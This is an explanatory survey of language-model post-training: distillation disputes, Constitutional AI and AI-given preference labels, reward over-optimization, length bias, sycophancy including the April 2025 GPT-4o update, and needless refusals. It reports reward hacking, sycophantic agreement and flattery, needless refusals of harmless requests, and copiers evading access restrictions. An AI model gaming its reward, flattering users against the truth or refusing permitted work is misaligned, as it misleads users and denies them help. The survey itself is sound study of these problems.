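| Stage | Exam questions (MMLU) | Python (HumanEval) | Arithmetic problems (GSM8K) | Exact instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 81.1 | 57.3 | – | – |
| After 800,000 programming examples | 72.2 | 70.7 | 77.6 | 46.4 |
| After 200,000 general examples | 78.3 | 66.5 | 87.9 | 61.4 |
| After training on comparisons | 78.7 | 73.2 | 92.3 | 79.9 |

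Post-training brought no gain on MMLU, which depends heavily on knowledge. A small difference means little here, because the base model had five examples in its prompt and the later versions had none, but the result fits the view that fine-tuning adds few facts. Programming improved a great deal, which Gudibande and colleagues had not seen when they trained on general conversations. NVIDIA had used a large set of programming examples and had a model check them for correctness. The improvement in arithmetic is harder to interpret, because the comparisons included problems from GSM8K's training set.

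The Allen Institute for AI took a similar approach with Tülu 3 later that year, using stronger models to write prompts and answers for specific skills such as mathematics and programming. The 2023 criticism therefore still applies to small, general collections of chatbot answers, but not to large, filtered sets that teach a strong base model a specific skill.

### The dispute over distillation

Distillation also raised the question of who may use a model's answers. OpenAI's ban on using its models' answers to build competing models was one of three reasons Taori and colleagues ruled out commercial use of Alpaca. NVIDIA avoided the problem by using Mixtral's answers, and NVIDIA's own licence lets others train on Nemotron's output.

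In 2026 this became a dispute between governments. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic said this broke its terms of service and regional restrictions. It also called distillation a widely used and legitimate method, which leading companies use to make smaller versions of their own models. The same month, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to the law and security site Just Security.

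In a joint advisory in September, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), also accused the Chinese companies Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI of copying, and said that the Chinese government probably knew. They described premium subscriptions shared by teams of developers and a grey market of intermediaries, known as "transfer stations", that hide where requests come from. They advised American companies to watch for unusual usage, share information with one another, and subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers.

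The advisory calls distillation the core of these companies' strategy, but the agencies inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the published figures don't measure how much China's AI industry as a whole depends on distillation. At least one detail also looks wrong. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after that period, and DeepSeek had released R1 in early 2025. DeepSeek updated its models later, which may explain the confusion.

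Copying on this scale plausibly works. If each of the 16 million exchanges with Claude contained 500 tokens, they would total 8 billion tokens, more than 50 times the largest set that Gudibande and colleagues tried. The agencies say that the companies wanted specific skills, such as programming and step-by-step reasoning. These companies also have strong base models of their own, and Gudibande and colleagues had predicted that anyone with an equally good base model could easily copy a company's fine-tuning.

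Anthropic's argument that copied models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards is less clear-cut. In the 2023 experiments, imitations of ChatGPT became less toxic as they trained on more of its conversations, because they learned to decline some requests. Whether safeguards carry over probably depends on what data the copier collects, since ordinary conversations include refusals and programming tasks contain hardly any.

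American responses have so far been mostly technical. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic stopped letting users edit a conversation's history, an ability that had helped them extract the model's reasoning. As of October, the government had not put any of the accused companies on its trade blacklist, the Entity List. A bipartisan bill would produce official guidance for companies (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass another bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that China has threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese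 models.

Martindale notes that companies may be able to block direct copying but will find it much harder to stop people from buying conversations from third parties. In 2023, Gudibande and colleagues gathered their ChatGPT conversations from public websites and chat servers, without sending any requests to OpenAI.

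## Preference labels given by models, from late 2022

Models can replace human labelers in judging which of two responses is better, as well as in writing training answers. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model makes the comparisons, and the rest of RLHF stays the same. Anthropic introduced the term in December 2022.

### Constitutional AI

Anthropic had trained its earlier assistants to be harmless using labels from crowdworkers, who tended to reward flat refusals. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced these with labels from a model that applied a short list of written principles, which they called a constitution.

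Training began by having an assistant critique and revise its own replies. RLHF had trained this assistant to be helpful but not harmless, so it went along with harmful requests. In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the assistant recommends an app called VeryEasyHack. The program then adds an instruction to identify ways in which this reply is harmful, unethical or illegal, and the assistant writes that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. The program adds a second instruction to rewrite the reply without the harmful content, and the new reply advises against the idea and warns of legal trouble.

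The researchers wrote 16 principles for this stage, each with its own wording of the two instructions. Every prompt went through four rounds, and the program picked a principle at random for each round, so the 182,831 prompts produced about 731,000 revised replies. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the first revision usually removed most of the harm. With large models, asking for a revision without a critique worked almost as well. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques because they may make the model's reasoning easier to follow.

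Anthropic then fine-tuned a base model on the original prompts paired with the revised replies. The training examples left out the critiques and principles, so the model learned to give improved answers straight away. To keep it useful, the team also trained it on ordinary requests paired with the helpful assistant's answers.

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two replies to each harmful prompt, and a separate feedback model compared them. For the wifi question, reply A might decline and suggest asking the neighbour for the password, while reply B might decline but mention that many people never change their router's default password. The feedback model received the conversation, a principle drawn from another set of 16, and the two replies as options in a multiple-choice question. One principle was to choose the less harmful reply, the one "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly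 person would more likely say". The feedback model's prompt ended with "The answer is:", and the probabilities it gave the two options became the label.

If the feedback model gives A a probability $p$ of 70%, the reward model's loss for this pair uses both possibilities:

$$L = -p \log \sigma(r_A - r_B) - (1-p) \log \sigma(r_B - r_A)$$

This loss is lowest when the gap between the scores is $\log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$. With a label of 100%, widening the gap always lowers the loss. That became a problem when Bai and colleagues let the feedback model reason step by step before choosing. Its probabilities were then nearly always close to 0 or 1, and the assistants trained on them gave more extreme responses. They got better results by limiting the labels to between 40% and 60%, which caps the target gap at 0.41.

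The experiment replaced human labels only for harmlessness. The reward model was trained on 182,831 harmlessness comparisons made by the feedback model and 135,296 helpfulness comparisons made by people. People also wrote 42,496 of the harmful prompts, all of the principles, and the worked examples that showed the models what to do.

Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant more harmless than one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness, and not much less helpful. It almost never dodged a question. When the team trained it for too long, it became preachy and added phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to its answers.

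The test conditions favoured the new method, however. Bai and colleagues told the crowdworkers to prefer a thoughtful reply to an evasive one if both were equally harmless, but the workers whose labels had trained the rival assistant had received no such instruction. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the new definition of a good answer rather than from using a model to give the labels, and nobody collected new human labels under that definition to separate the two. Written principles do have a practical advantage, since a developer who changes them can have a model relabel everything, whereas new instructions for people require paying for new labels.

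A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *Paper: Constitutional AI* objected that the abstract describes a "harmless" assistant, while the results show only better scores for harmlessness and helpfulness. The criticism is fair because the crowdworkers' choices rank the assistants against one another and don't set a standard for what counts as harmless.

### AI and human labels on the same pairs

Because Anthropic had mixed both kinds of label, its experiment could not show whether AI labels were as good as human ones. Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google compared the two directly in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2024). They had the model PaLM 2 Large relabel the pairs of Reddit summaries that OpenAI's labelers had compared, along with the pairs in Anthropic's comparisons for helpful and harmless conversation. For each task, they then trained one policy on the human labels and another on the AI labels,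 both starting from the smallest PaLM 2 model.

The labeling prompt for summaries began by defining a good summary in terms of coherence, accuracy and coverage, much like the instructions that human labelers receive. The post and the two summaries followed. The prompt then asked which summary was better and why, and the model wrote its reasoning. The program added this reasoning to the prompt, followed by "Preferred Summary=", and read the model's probabilities for "1" and "2". It repeated the whole procedure with the summaries in the opposite order and averaged the results.

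Human raters compared the policies with each other and with a supervised baseline. Since both kinds of feedback made summaries longer, Lee and colleagues also estimated what the results would have been for responses of equal length:

| Result | As rated | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: AI labels beat baseline | 71% | 59% |
| Summaries: human labels beat baseline | 73% | 61% |
| Summaries: AI labels beat human labels | 50% | 47% |
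| Helpful replies: AI labels beat baseline | 63% | 61% |
| Helpful replies: human labels beat baseline | 64% | 61% |
| Helpful replies: AI labels beat human labels | 52% | 50% |
| Harmless replies: baseline | 64% | 64% |
| Harmless replies: human labels | 76% | 78% |
| Harmless replies: AI labels | 88% | 91% |

Human and AI labels were about equally good for summaries and helpfulness, and AI labels were clearly better for harmlessness. Length explains over half of the improvement in summaries, but it affected the policies trained on each kind of label almost equally.

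Raters liked policies trained with AI labels as much as those trained with human labels, even though the labels often differed. On summaries, PaLM 2 Large's labels matched confident human labels 78% of the time. A reward model trained on its labels predicted held-out human choices 74% of the time, compared with 79% for one trained on human labels. For helpfulness, the figures were 68% and 76%. Human labels made the reward models better at predicting human choices but didn't make raters like the policies more, so some of what a reward model learns from human labels probably reflects the habits of those particular labelers, which doesn't help the policy please other people.

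Lee and colleagues also trained a summarization policy on human and AI labels together, but adding the AI labels brought no benefit. This policy beat the baseline 71% of the time, compared with 74% for a policy trained on human labels alone, and the difference could be due to chance.

As a judge, the smallest PaLM 2 agreed with people only 63% of the time, but a policy trained on its labels still beat the baseline 68% of the time. Lee and colleagues also tried leaving out the reward model and having the judge rate each new response from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning. They averaged the ten possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities, instead of taking the most likely one. With the small judge, this method raised the policy's win rate on summaries from 68% to 74%. A likely reason is that the judge rates the policy's current responses, so its feedback doesn't go out of date.

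### What 100,000 labels cost

Lee and colleagues estimated that a label for a pair of summaries costs $0.06 from a model and $0.67 from a person. For the model, they took OpenAI's prices for GPT-4 in 2023 and counted 830 tokens of input and 61 of output for each order of the summaries:

$$2 \times \left(830 \times \frac{\$0.03}{1000} + 61 \times \frac{\$0.06}{1000}\right) \approx \$0.06$$

The estimated cost of a human label is Google's price for classifying text, about 11 cents per 50 words, applied to the 304 words in an average post with its two summaries.

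The estimate omits the cost of training labelers, the higher price of experts, and the work of setting up the model. It also seems to count the prompt once per order, although the model reads it twice, once to write the reasoning and once to choose. Counting both readings would raise the model's price to about 11 cents, which is still a sixth of the human price.

AI labels have become much cheaper since then. Lambert estimates that they cost under a cent each. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) measured their own costs at 1.0 cent per example for helpfulness and 1.9 cents for summaries. These prices cover writing the two responses and judging each pair 32 separate times. Nearly all the money went on judging, so each helpfulness judgement cost around 0.03 cents. They estimated the human price at $1.30.

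| Source of the prices | 100,000 AI labels | 100,000 human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | $6,000 | $67,000 |
| Lambert, 2026 | Under $1,000 | $100,000 or more |
| Banerjee and colleagues, helpfulness | $1,020 | $130,000 |

A developer with a fixed budget therefore chooses between a few human labels and many AI ones. Banerjee and colleagues tested that choice on three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. AI-labelled data gave most of its benefit within the first few hundred dollars, after which the gains levelled off or the models even got worse. At the same prices, the best human dataset for helpfulness hardly improved the models, because $1,000 bought only 769 examples. At $13,000, or 10,000 examples, human data overtook the best AI-labelled result for two of the three models. For summaries, human data never matched the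 AI-labelled data. Splitting $13,000 between the two kinds of data generally did worse than spending it all on the better one.

These results are weaker evidence about labels than the experiment by Lee and colleagues, because the human and AI datasets also contained different prompts and responses. A language model also judged the final answers, which may have favored models trained on text and labels from other language models. In a small but reassuring check on 50 answers per task, this judge agreed with each of two researchers from the study about as often as the two agreed with each other.

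### Order, length and the judge's own style

A model judge's choice can depend on which response comes first. When Lee and colleagues swapped the order of two summaries, the largest PaLM 2 picked the same position both times in 18% of cases, the middle-sized model in 21%, and the smallest in 56%. Random choice would give 50%. In these cases, the largest model nearly always favoured the first summary, while the two smaller ones favoured the second.

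This bias is fairly easy to reduce by averaging over both orders. If a judge gives summary A an 80% chance of being better when A comes first, but only 40% when it comes second, the average is 60%, a weak preference for A. Banerjee and colleagues instead shuffled the order for each of their 32 judgements and took a majority vote.

Length is harder to deal with, since a longer answer is sometimes better because it contains more. Both people and model judges are known to favour long answers. In the Google experiment, switching from human to AI labels made little difference to length, as summaries grew from 132 characters to 161 with human labels and 164 with AI labels.

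Lambert also cites studies in which models preferred their own responses to those of other models. This bias distorts rankings in evaluation, and in training it could gradually pull the policy towards the judge's style by rewarding it. Partly in response, developers have built models specifically for judging, but Lambert finds that few documented training recipes use them. He thinks most developers don't need one, because the leading general models have had extensive training as judges.

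### Are human labels noisy and AI labels biased?

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. Collecting more labels for each pair can cancel out noise but not bias. If people independently pick the better response 70% of the time, a majority vote of three people is right 78% of the time, and a vote of nine is right 90%. But if a model picks the better response in 70% of pairs and always gives the same answer for a given pair, asking it nine times leaves its accuracy at 70%.

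AI judges behave much like this. On average, the judge that labelled data for Banerjee and colleagues gave the same answer in 92% of its votes on a helpfulness pair and 88% of its votes on a pair of summaries. Lee and colleagues found that the average of 16 judgements, made with some randomness in the reasoning, agreed with people less often than a single judgement made without randomness.

Different models also tend to make the same mistakes. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 3,957 questions with reliable answers, such as whether an AI agent's plan was safe. The errors of two models, Claude Sonnet and Gemini, had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.41 for those of a model and a group of three people. People are therefore more useful than a second model for catching a model's errors.

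AI labels appear to have little noise partly because the usual comparison is between a model and itself. Banerjee and colleagues found that two different models agreed on 84% of helpfulness pairs and 66% of summaries, while two people agreed on 80% and 60%. By this measure, models are only slightly less noisy than people, but a developer who uses only one model as a judge never sees the disagreement.

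The claim that human labels have little bias is weaker. Anthropic's workers consistently rewarded evasion, and OpenAI's labelers in 2019 rewarded copied sentences. Human labels can also measure the wrong thing. Banerjee and colleagues tested one dataset that used votes on Reddit comments as preferences, but those votes depend on humour and visibility as well as helpfulness. All three models were worse after training on it, and more data didn't help.

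The abstract of a talk at ICML, a machine learning conference, argues that some of the apparent noise in human labels is also lasting disagreement rather than error. Collecting more labels doesn't remove it. Lambert's rule works best as advice about a single AI judge, whose errors repeat and don't shrink as the dataset grows. For human labels, it holds only if the instructions are good and the labelers are trying to answer the same question.

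### Sending only the hard cases to people

If a model labels easy pairs well, a developer could pay people to label only the hard ones. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft project, tried this on Anthropic's conversations and OpenAI's Reddit summaries. The difficulty is finding the model's mistakes without already having the human labels.

GPT-4o first labelled every pair, and a reward model was trained on those labels. The pairs were then sorted by score gap, which is the reward model's score for the response GPT-4o preferred minus its score for the other. A large positive gap means the label fits the general pattern, so it is probably right. A small or negative gap suggests a hard case or a mistake. If the gap was strongly negative, the program reversed the label automatically. People labelled pairs from the uncertain range just above these.

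The program trained a new reward model on the human labels, each repeated several times to give it more weight, and on the AI labels that looked most reliable. After several rounds, the final reward model labelled the whole dataset. People had labelled only 6% of the conversations and 7% of the summaries. These are the shares of cases in which a judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, preferred each trained model to a supervised baseline:

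| Labels | Conversations | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels for random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels for hard pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Choosing which pairs people labelled mattered more than simply adding human labels. At Lambert's prices, labelling 100,000 pairs this way would cost about $7,000 instead of $100,000, although people may charge more per pair if they only get the hard ones. The researchers think their method beat fully human labelling because it filtered out noisy labels.

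The Microsoft project's reward models predicted held-out human choices about 90% of the time, while the one that Lee and colleagues trained entirely on human labels reached 76% on Anthropic's helpful conversations. The Microsoft test labels were therefore probably easier to predict, and a developer with messier data should expect lower accuracy.

Hybrid Preferences, another method from 2025, considers different ways of dividing the pairs between people and a model for labeling, predicts how good the resulting reward model would be for each, and picks the most promising division. According to *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), the method's developers tested the reward models and used them to select the best of several responses, but did not train policies with them. The paper also points out that if people label only some pairs, the choice of pairs affects whose preferences the training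 data represents accurately.

The experiments by Shi and colleagues show that dividing the work between people and a model can be hard. People were right and Claude Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of the questions, so a perfect system for choosing between them would have been right 78.0% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone and 62.5% for people alone. But across 260 setups, even the best selection rules averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources. The Microsoft project may have had a different result partly because Xu and colleagues counted the human label as correct by definition, so sending a pair to people could never make its label worse. In Shi and colleagues' tests, which had known answers, people were wrong and Sonnet was right on 15.5% of the questions.

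When raters could see Sonnet's three best answers, their accuracy on the questions that Sonnet got wrong fell from 37% to 21%. A developer who wants people to correct a model's labels should probably not show them those labels first.

### A rubric for every prompt

Asking only which of two answers is better leaves the criteria up to the judge. From late 2024, developers increasingly gave judges a rubric for each prompt instead. Lambert describes a method in which a model, rather than a professional, writes the rubrics. In one of his examples, a museum curator asks for five obscure artifacts for an exhibition on ancient mysteries. The rubric's hard rules require exactly five artifacts, each from a different culture and period, and an account of each one's mysterious origins. Under its looser principles, the answer should use clear, engaging language and leave out irrelevant details.

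To use a rubric in reinforcement learning, a program has to turn an answer's results on the rubric into a number. Under one set of instructions, a rubric for a science question has 7 to 20 criteria, with weights of 1 to 5 for good features and −1 or −2 for common mistakes. If a rubric has good features worth 5, 4 and 1 and a mistake worth −2, an answer with the two most important features and the mistake scores 5 + 4 − 2 = 7 out of 10. The policy writes several answers to each prompt, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

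Rubrics extend reinforcement learning to tasks whose answers a program can't check. Lambert reports clear gains in scientific reasoning and factuality, and developers have also applied rubrics to long research reports. Preparing the data takes more work because every prompt needs its own rubric, so developers often start from a general rubric for the subject.

A rubric probably reduces some of the judge's biases. The judge's preferences about style can hardly affect a count of artifacts, though they can easily affect a decision about whether a description is engaging. A rubric also adds a new source of error, because the policy gets no reward for a quality that the rubric's writer forgot.

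### Constitutions and specifications in training

Bai and colleagues chose the 2022 principles for research, in what they called a "fairly ad hoc" way, and said that a larger group of people should redevelop them. Anthropic has since published a constitution for its Claude models, and Lambert reports that the company still updates it and trains on it. According to Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, an early version was used at two points in training, as in the original experiment. Anthropic has also tried training models on principles that outside groups drew up together.

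OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. The company trained reasoning models such as o1 with a related method, deliberative alignment, in which the model refers to written safety policies while learning to follow them. In Constitutional AI, by contrast, the assistant can learn from revised answers and a reward model's scores without seeing the principles.

Publishing a model's written principles makes the developer's aims easier to examine. Bai and colleagues argued that readers can learn little about what a model has learned to value from tens of thousands of human labels, even if the labels are public, because nobody can take in so many choices. Anyone can read 16 principles and object to one of them. But a principle such as choosing what a wise and ethical person would say leaves most of the decision to the model, so readers would also need to see how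 the model judged actual cases. Written principles also don't settle whose preferences a model should follow, but move that decision from the labelers to whoever writes the principles.

### Where developers still buy human labels

Lambert recommends that newcomers begin with AI feedback, but expects larger projects to add human labels eventually. NVIDIA, for example, has trained several recent models on a mixture of AI feedback and human comparisons from Scale AI. He notes that nobody has properly studied why human labels remain valuable. They may give a company finer control over a model's personality or its behavior in the company's product.

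The reasons for using human labels are clearer in some settings. Lee and colleagues consider trained human experts the standard to aim for in medicine, law and employment, where a biased label could do serious harm. Xu and colleagues note that some companies let only their own specialists read private documents in full, which makes it hard for an outside developer to write a good prompt for an AI judge.

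Developers also need people to check the models that act as judges. *OSReward* (2026) tests models that judge whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer. Six computer science students provided the correct verdicts. They first tried out the software, then replayed each agent's actions step by step. Three of them judged each recording independently and wrote down their reasons, and experienced researchers settled disagreements. The work took about 800 hours.

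## What goes wrong when models are trained on approval

A reward model only predicts which responses labelers would choose, so a policy can raise its score either by giving better responses or by giving ones that the reward model overrates. Early in training, most gains reflect real improvement because the starting model has many obvious faults. Later, exploiting the reward model's errors becomes an easier way to raise the score. Researchers call the result over-optimization or reward hacking. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

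### Measuring over-optimization

To watch this happen, researchers need to know how good the responses really are at many points in training, which would take an enormous number of human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human labellers with a model. They treated the scores from InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used most of these labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, as imperfect copies. They then optimized policies against a copy and checked the results with the gold model.

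They optimized in two ways. One was PPO, without a KL penalty in most runs. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which a model writes $n$ responses and a program keeps the one with the highest score. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these curves fit the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

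The $\alpha$ term makes the true score rise, and the $\beta$ term eventually pulls it down again. For best-of-$n$, the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so $d$ follows directly from the number of responses. With invented values of 1 for $\alpha$ and 0.25 for $\beta$, the true score changes like this:

| Responses to choose from | $d$ | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| About 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
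| About 150 | 2 | 1.00 |
| About 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| About 24 million | 4 | 0 |

The copy's own score keeps rising, so a developer who looked only at that score would not see the decline. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using experiments with up to 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Gao and colleagues think the main cause of the fall in true quality is that the policy moves towards responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. Random error in the reward model can't explain the fall. If its scores were true quality plus ordinary noise, and the two varied equally, true quality would still rise, by half as much as the score.

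Larger reward models delayed the decline. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 the reward models were hardly better than chance. A larger policy did not exploit the reward model more than a small one. The KL penalty worked like stopping the training early, since the true score at any given distance from the starting model was the same with or without it. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings. Their formula suggests that collecting fresh labels should help. If a developer covers the same distance in $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, the predicted gain is $\beta d \log k$, though the researchers did not test this.

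*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that DPO and similar methods also over-optimize, even though they use no separate reward model, and that the reinforcement learning curve above fits their results well. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and added the amount of preference data to the scaling law. Their version explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

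These experiments use a gold model in place of people, so they measure how far a reward model departs from its labels but not the difference between the labels and what people actually want. Several of the best-known failures involve both problems.

### Longer answers

RLHF usually makes answers longer, which is sometimes an improvement. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (*A Long Way to Go*, 2023) tested how much of the gain in reward came from changes other than length. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three preference datasets and compared responses of similar length from before and after training.

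Training on WebGPT, a set of human judgements of long answers to questions, lengthened the average answer from 100 tokens to 230. The reward rose by 0.82 overall, but by only 0.02 among answers of similar length. With length controlled in the same way, 27% of the gain remained on a set of synthetic preferences about conversations, and 53% remained on technical questions, where the answers were already near the length limit.

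Singhal and colleagues then removed the reward model and rewarded answers only for being close to a target length. On WebGPT, a panel of simulated judges built from OpenAI's models preferred the resulting answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary PPO. The judges' preference for longer answers doesn't explain this result, because picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave 141 tokens, compared with an average of 118 for the new answers, but a win rate of only 48%. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty prevented repetitive padding, so the policy had to reach the target length with more descriptive text.

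They also tried to stop the growth. These are the results of several changes on WebGPT:

| Training | Average length in tokens | Preferred to standard PPO |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 100 | 42% |
| Standard PPO | 230 | – |
| PPO with rescaled rewards | 128 | 49% |
| PPO without updates from long answers | 127 | 48% |
| PPO with three times the KL penalty | 120 | 45% |

So on this dataset developers could remove most of the extra length with little loss, but no remedy worked in every case. Subtracting a penalty for length made training fail on two of the three datasets. Balancing the WebGPT comparisons by length removed the reward model's preference for long answers, but its accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. The model had apparently learned little about these answers except their length. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment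 Algorithms* found that correcting for length in DPO-type methods did not fix over-optimization and may have made it worse.

### Telling users what they want to hear

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to seek approval at the expense of accuracy, for example by agreeing with a user who is wrong. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument or poem more when the user claimed to have written it. GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest rice producer in 2020, then switched to India when the user doubted the answer. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when challenged this way. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. When a user attributed a famous poem to the wrong poet,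 the assistants repeated the error in their analysis, although they could identify the real poet when asked.

To look for the cause, the team had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data for 23 features, such as how truthful or assertive each response was. They then used a statistical model to predict from these features which response people had chosen. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, though no single feature changed the chance of a response being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. People also favoured truthful responses.

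A second test used 266 common misconceptions. The reward model for Claude 2 scored a persuasive response that endorsed the misconception above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. Corrections with an explanation usually scored higher than the false response, but for the hardest misconceptions the false response still scored higher 45% of the time. The test was severe because the team had picked each false response from 4,096 attempts for its high score with another reward model. Human judges also did worse on harder misconceptions.

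Training on approval is only part of the cause of sycophancy. Claude 2 already showed some sycophancy before its reinforcement learning began. During that training, it gave more biased feedback and repeated users' mistakes more often. But when the team used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 responses, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured declined. The selected responses were less sycophantic still when the team put a user's request for truthful answers at the start of each conversation the reward model scored. Even then, they were much more sycophantic than those chosen by an ideal judge that always preferred the truth.

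### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered users, encouraged their anger and doubts, and urged them to act on impulse. In one widely shared example, it congratulated a user who said they had stopped taking prescribed psychiatric medication.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like a response. The update changed how OpenAI used user feedback, memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal,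 which had been keeping sycophancy down, and that users' ratings sometimes favoured agreeable answers.

In OpenAI's tests before release, the update did well on the standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers than to these impressions and released the update.

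By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

In its second explanation, OpenAI promised to change its release process. It would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let problems with behaviour or honesty block a launch even when user tests looked good. It would also release some updates to volunteers first, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

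OpenAI published no measurements of how much each change had contributed, so outsiders can't check its diagnosis. But it's fairly clear that testing failed because the company trained the model partly on users' approval and then used users' approval to decide whether the training had worked. Casper, Davies and colleagues had warned two years earlier, in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), that training and evaluation tend to fail together when both rely on human approval.

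### Sycophancy in models of 2026

Agreeing with a user is often right, so a count of all agreements overstates the problem. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) counted only agreement with claims that called for correction or qualification. They wrote 3,298 messages designed to elicit such agreement and sent them to 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus. Failure rates ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. The messages were deliberately difficult, so the rates in ordinary conversations may be quite different. Still, such a wide range means that training an assistant does not inevitably make it heavily sycophantic.

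Models failed most often with users who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement, at an average rate of 34.2%, compared with 14.0% for the most open users. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message raised the failure rate in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. Products that remember their users may make the problem worse.

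The same study casts some doubt on the idea that labelers simply like flattery. In Anthropic's preference data, labelers chose the more agreeable response 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, and the rest were ties. Much of this preference came from cases where agreement was appropriate. For mistaken moral and personal claims, users of Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, favoured agreement by 23.4 points, while annotators from five countries in the Community Alignment dataset slightly favoured the less agreeable response. The choice of labelers and the instructions they get seem to matter a great deal. Even a modest preference can do harm, because RLHF can turn a small majority among labelers into nearly uniform behaviour in the policy.

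AI judges can also introduce sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write grading rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The harmony rubric rewarded avoiding contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". After training on rubrics that emphasized 20 such values, small Llama models agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% after training on rubrics for the opposite qualities. The team had picked these values because they were likely to cause trouble, whereas randomly chosen values sometimes raised sycophancy and sometimes lowered it.

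### Needless refusals

A model trained to be harmless can also refuse requests that would harm nobody, because the penalty for a harmful answer is much larger than the reward for a helpful one. Suppose a refusal scores 0, a helpful answer to an innocent request scores 1, and an answer to a harmful request scores −10. If a request has a probability $p$ of being harmful, answering it scores $(1-p) - 10p = 1 - 11p$ on average, so the model does better by refusing whenever $p$ is above about 9%. It would then refuse every request with a 10% chance of being harmful, even though about nine in ten of those requests are harmless. Labelers can make this worse, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did when they rewarded flat refusals.

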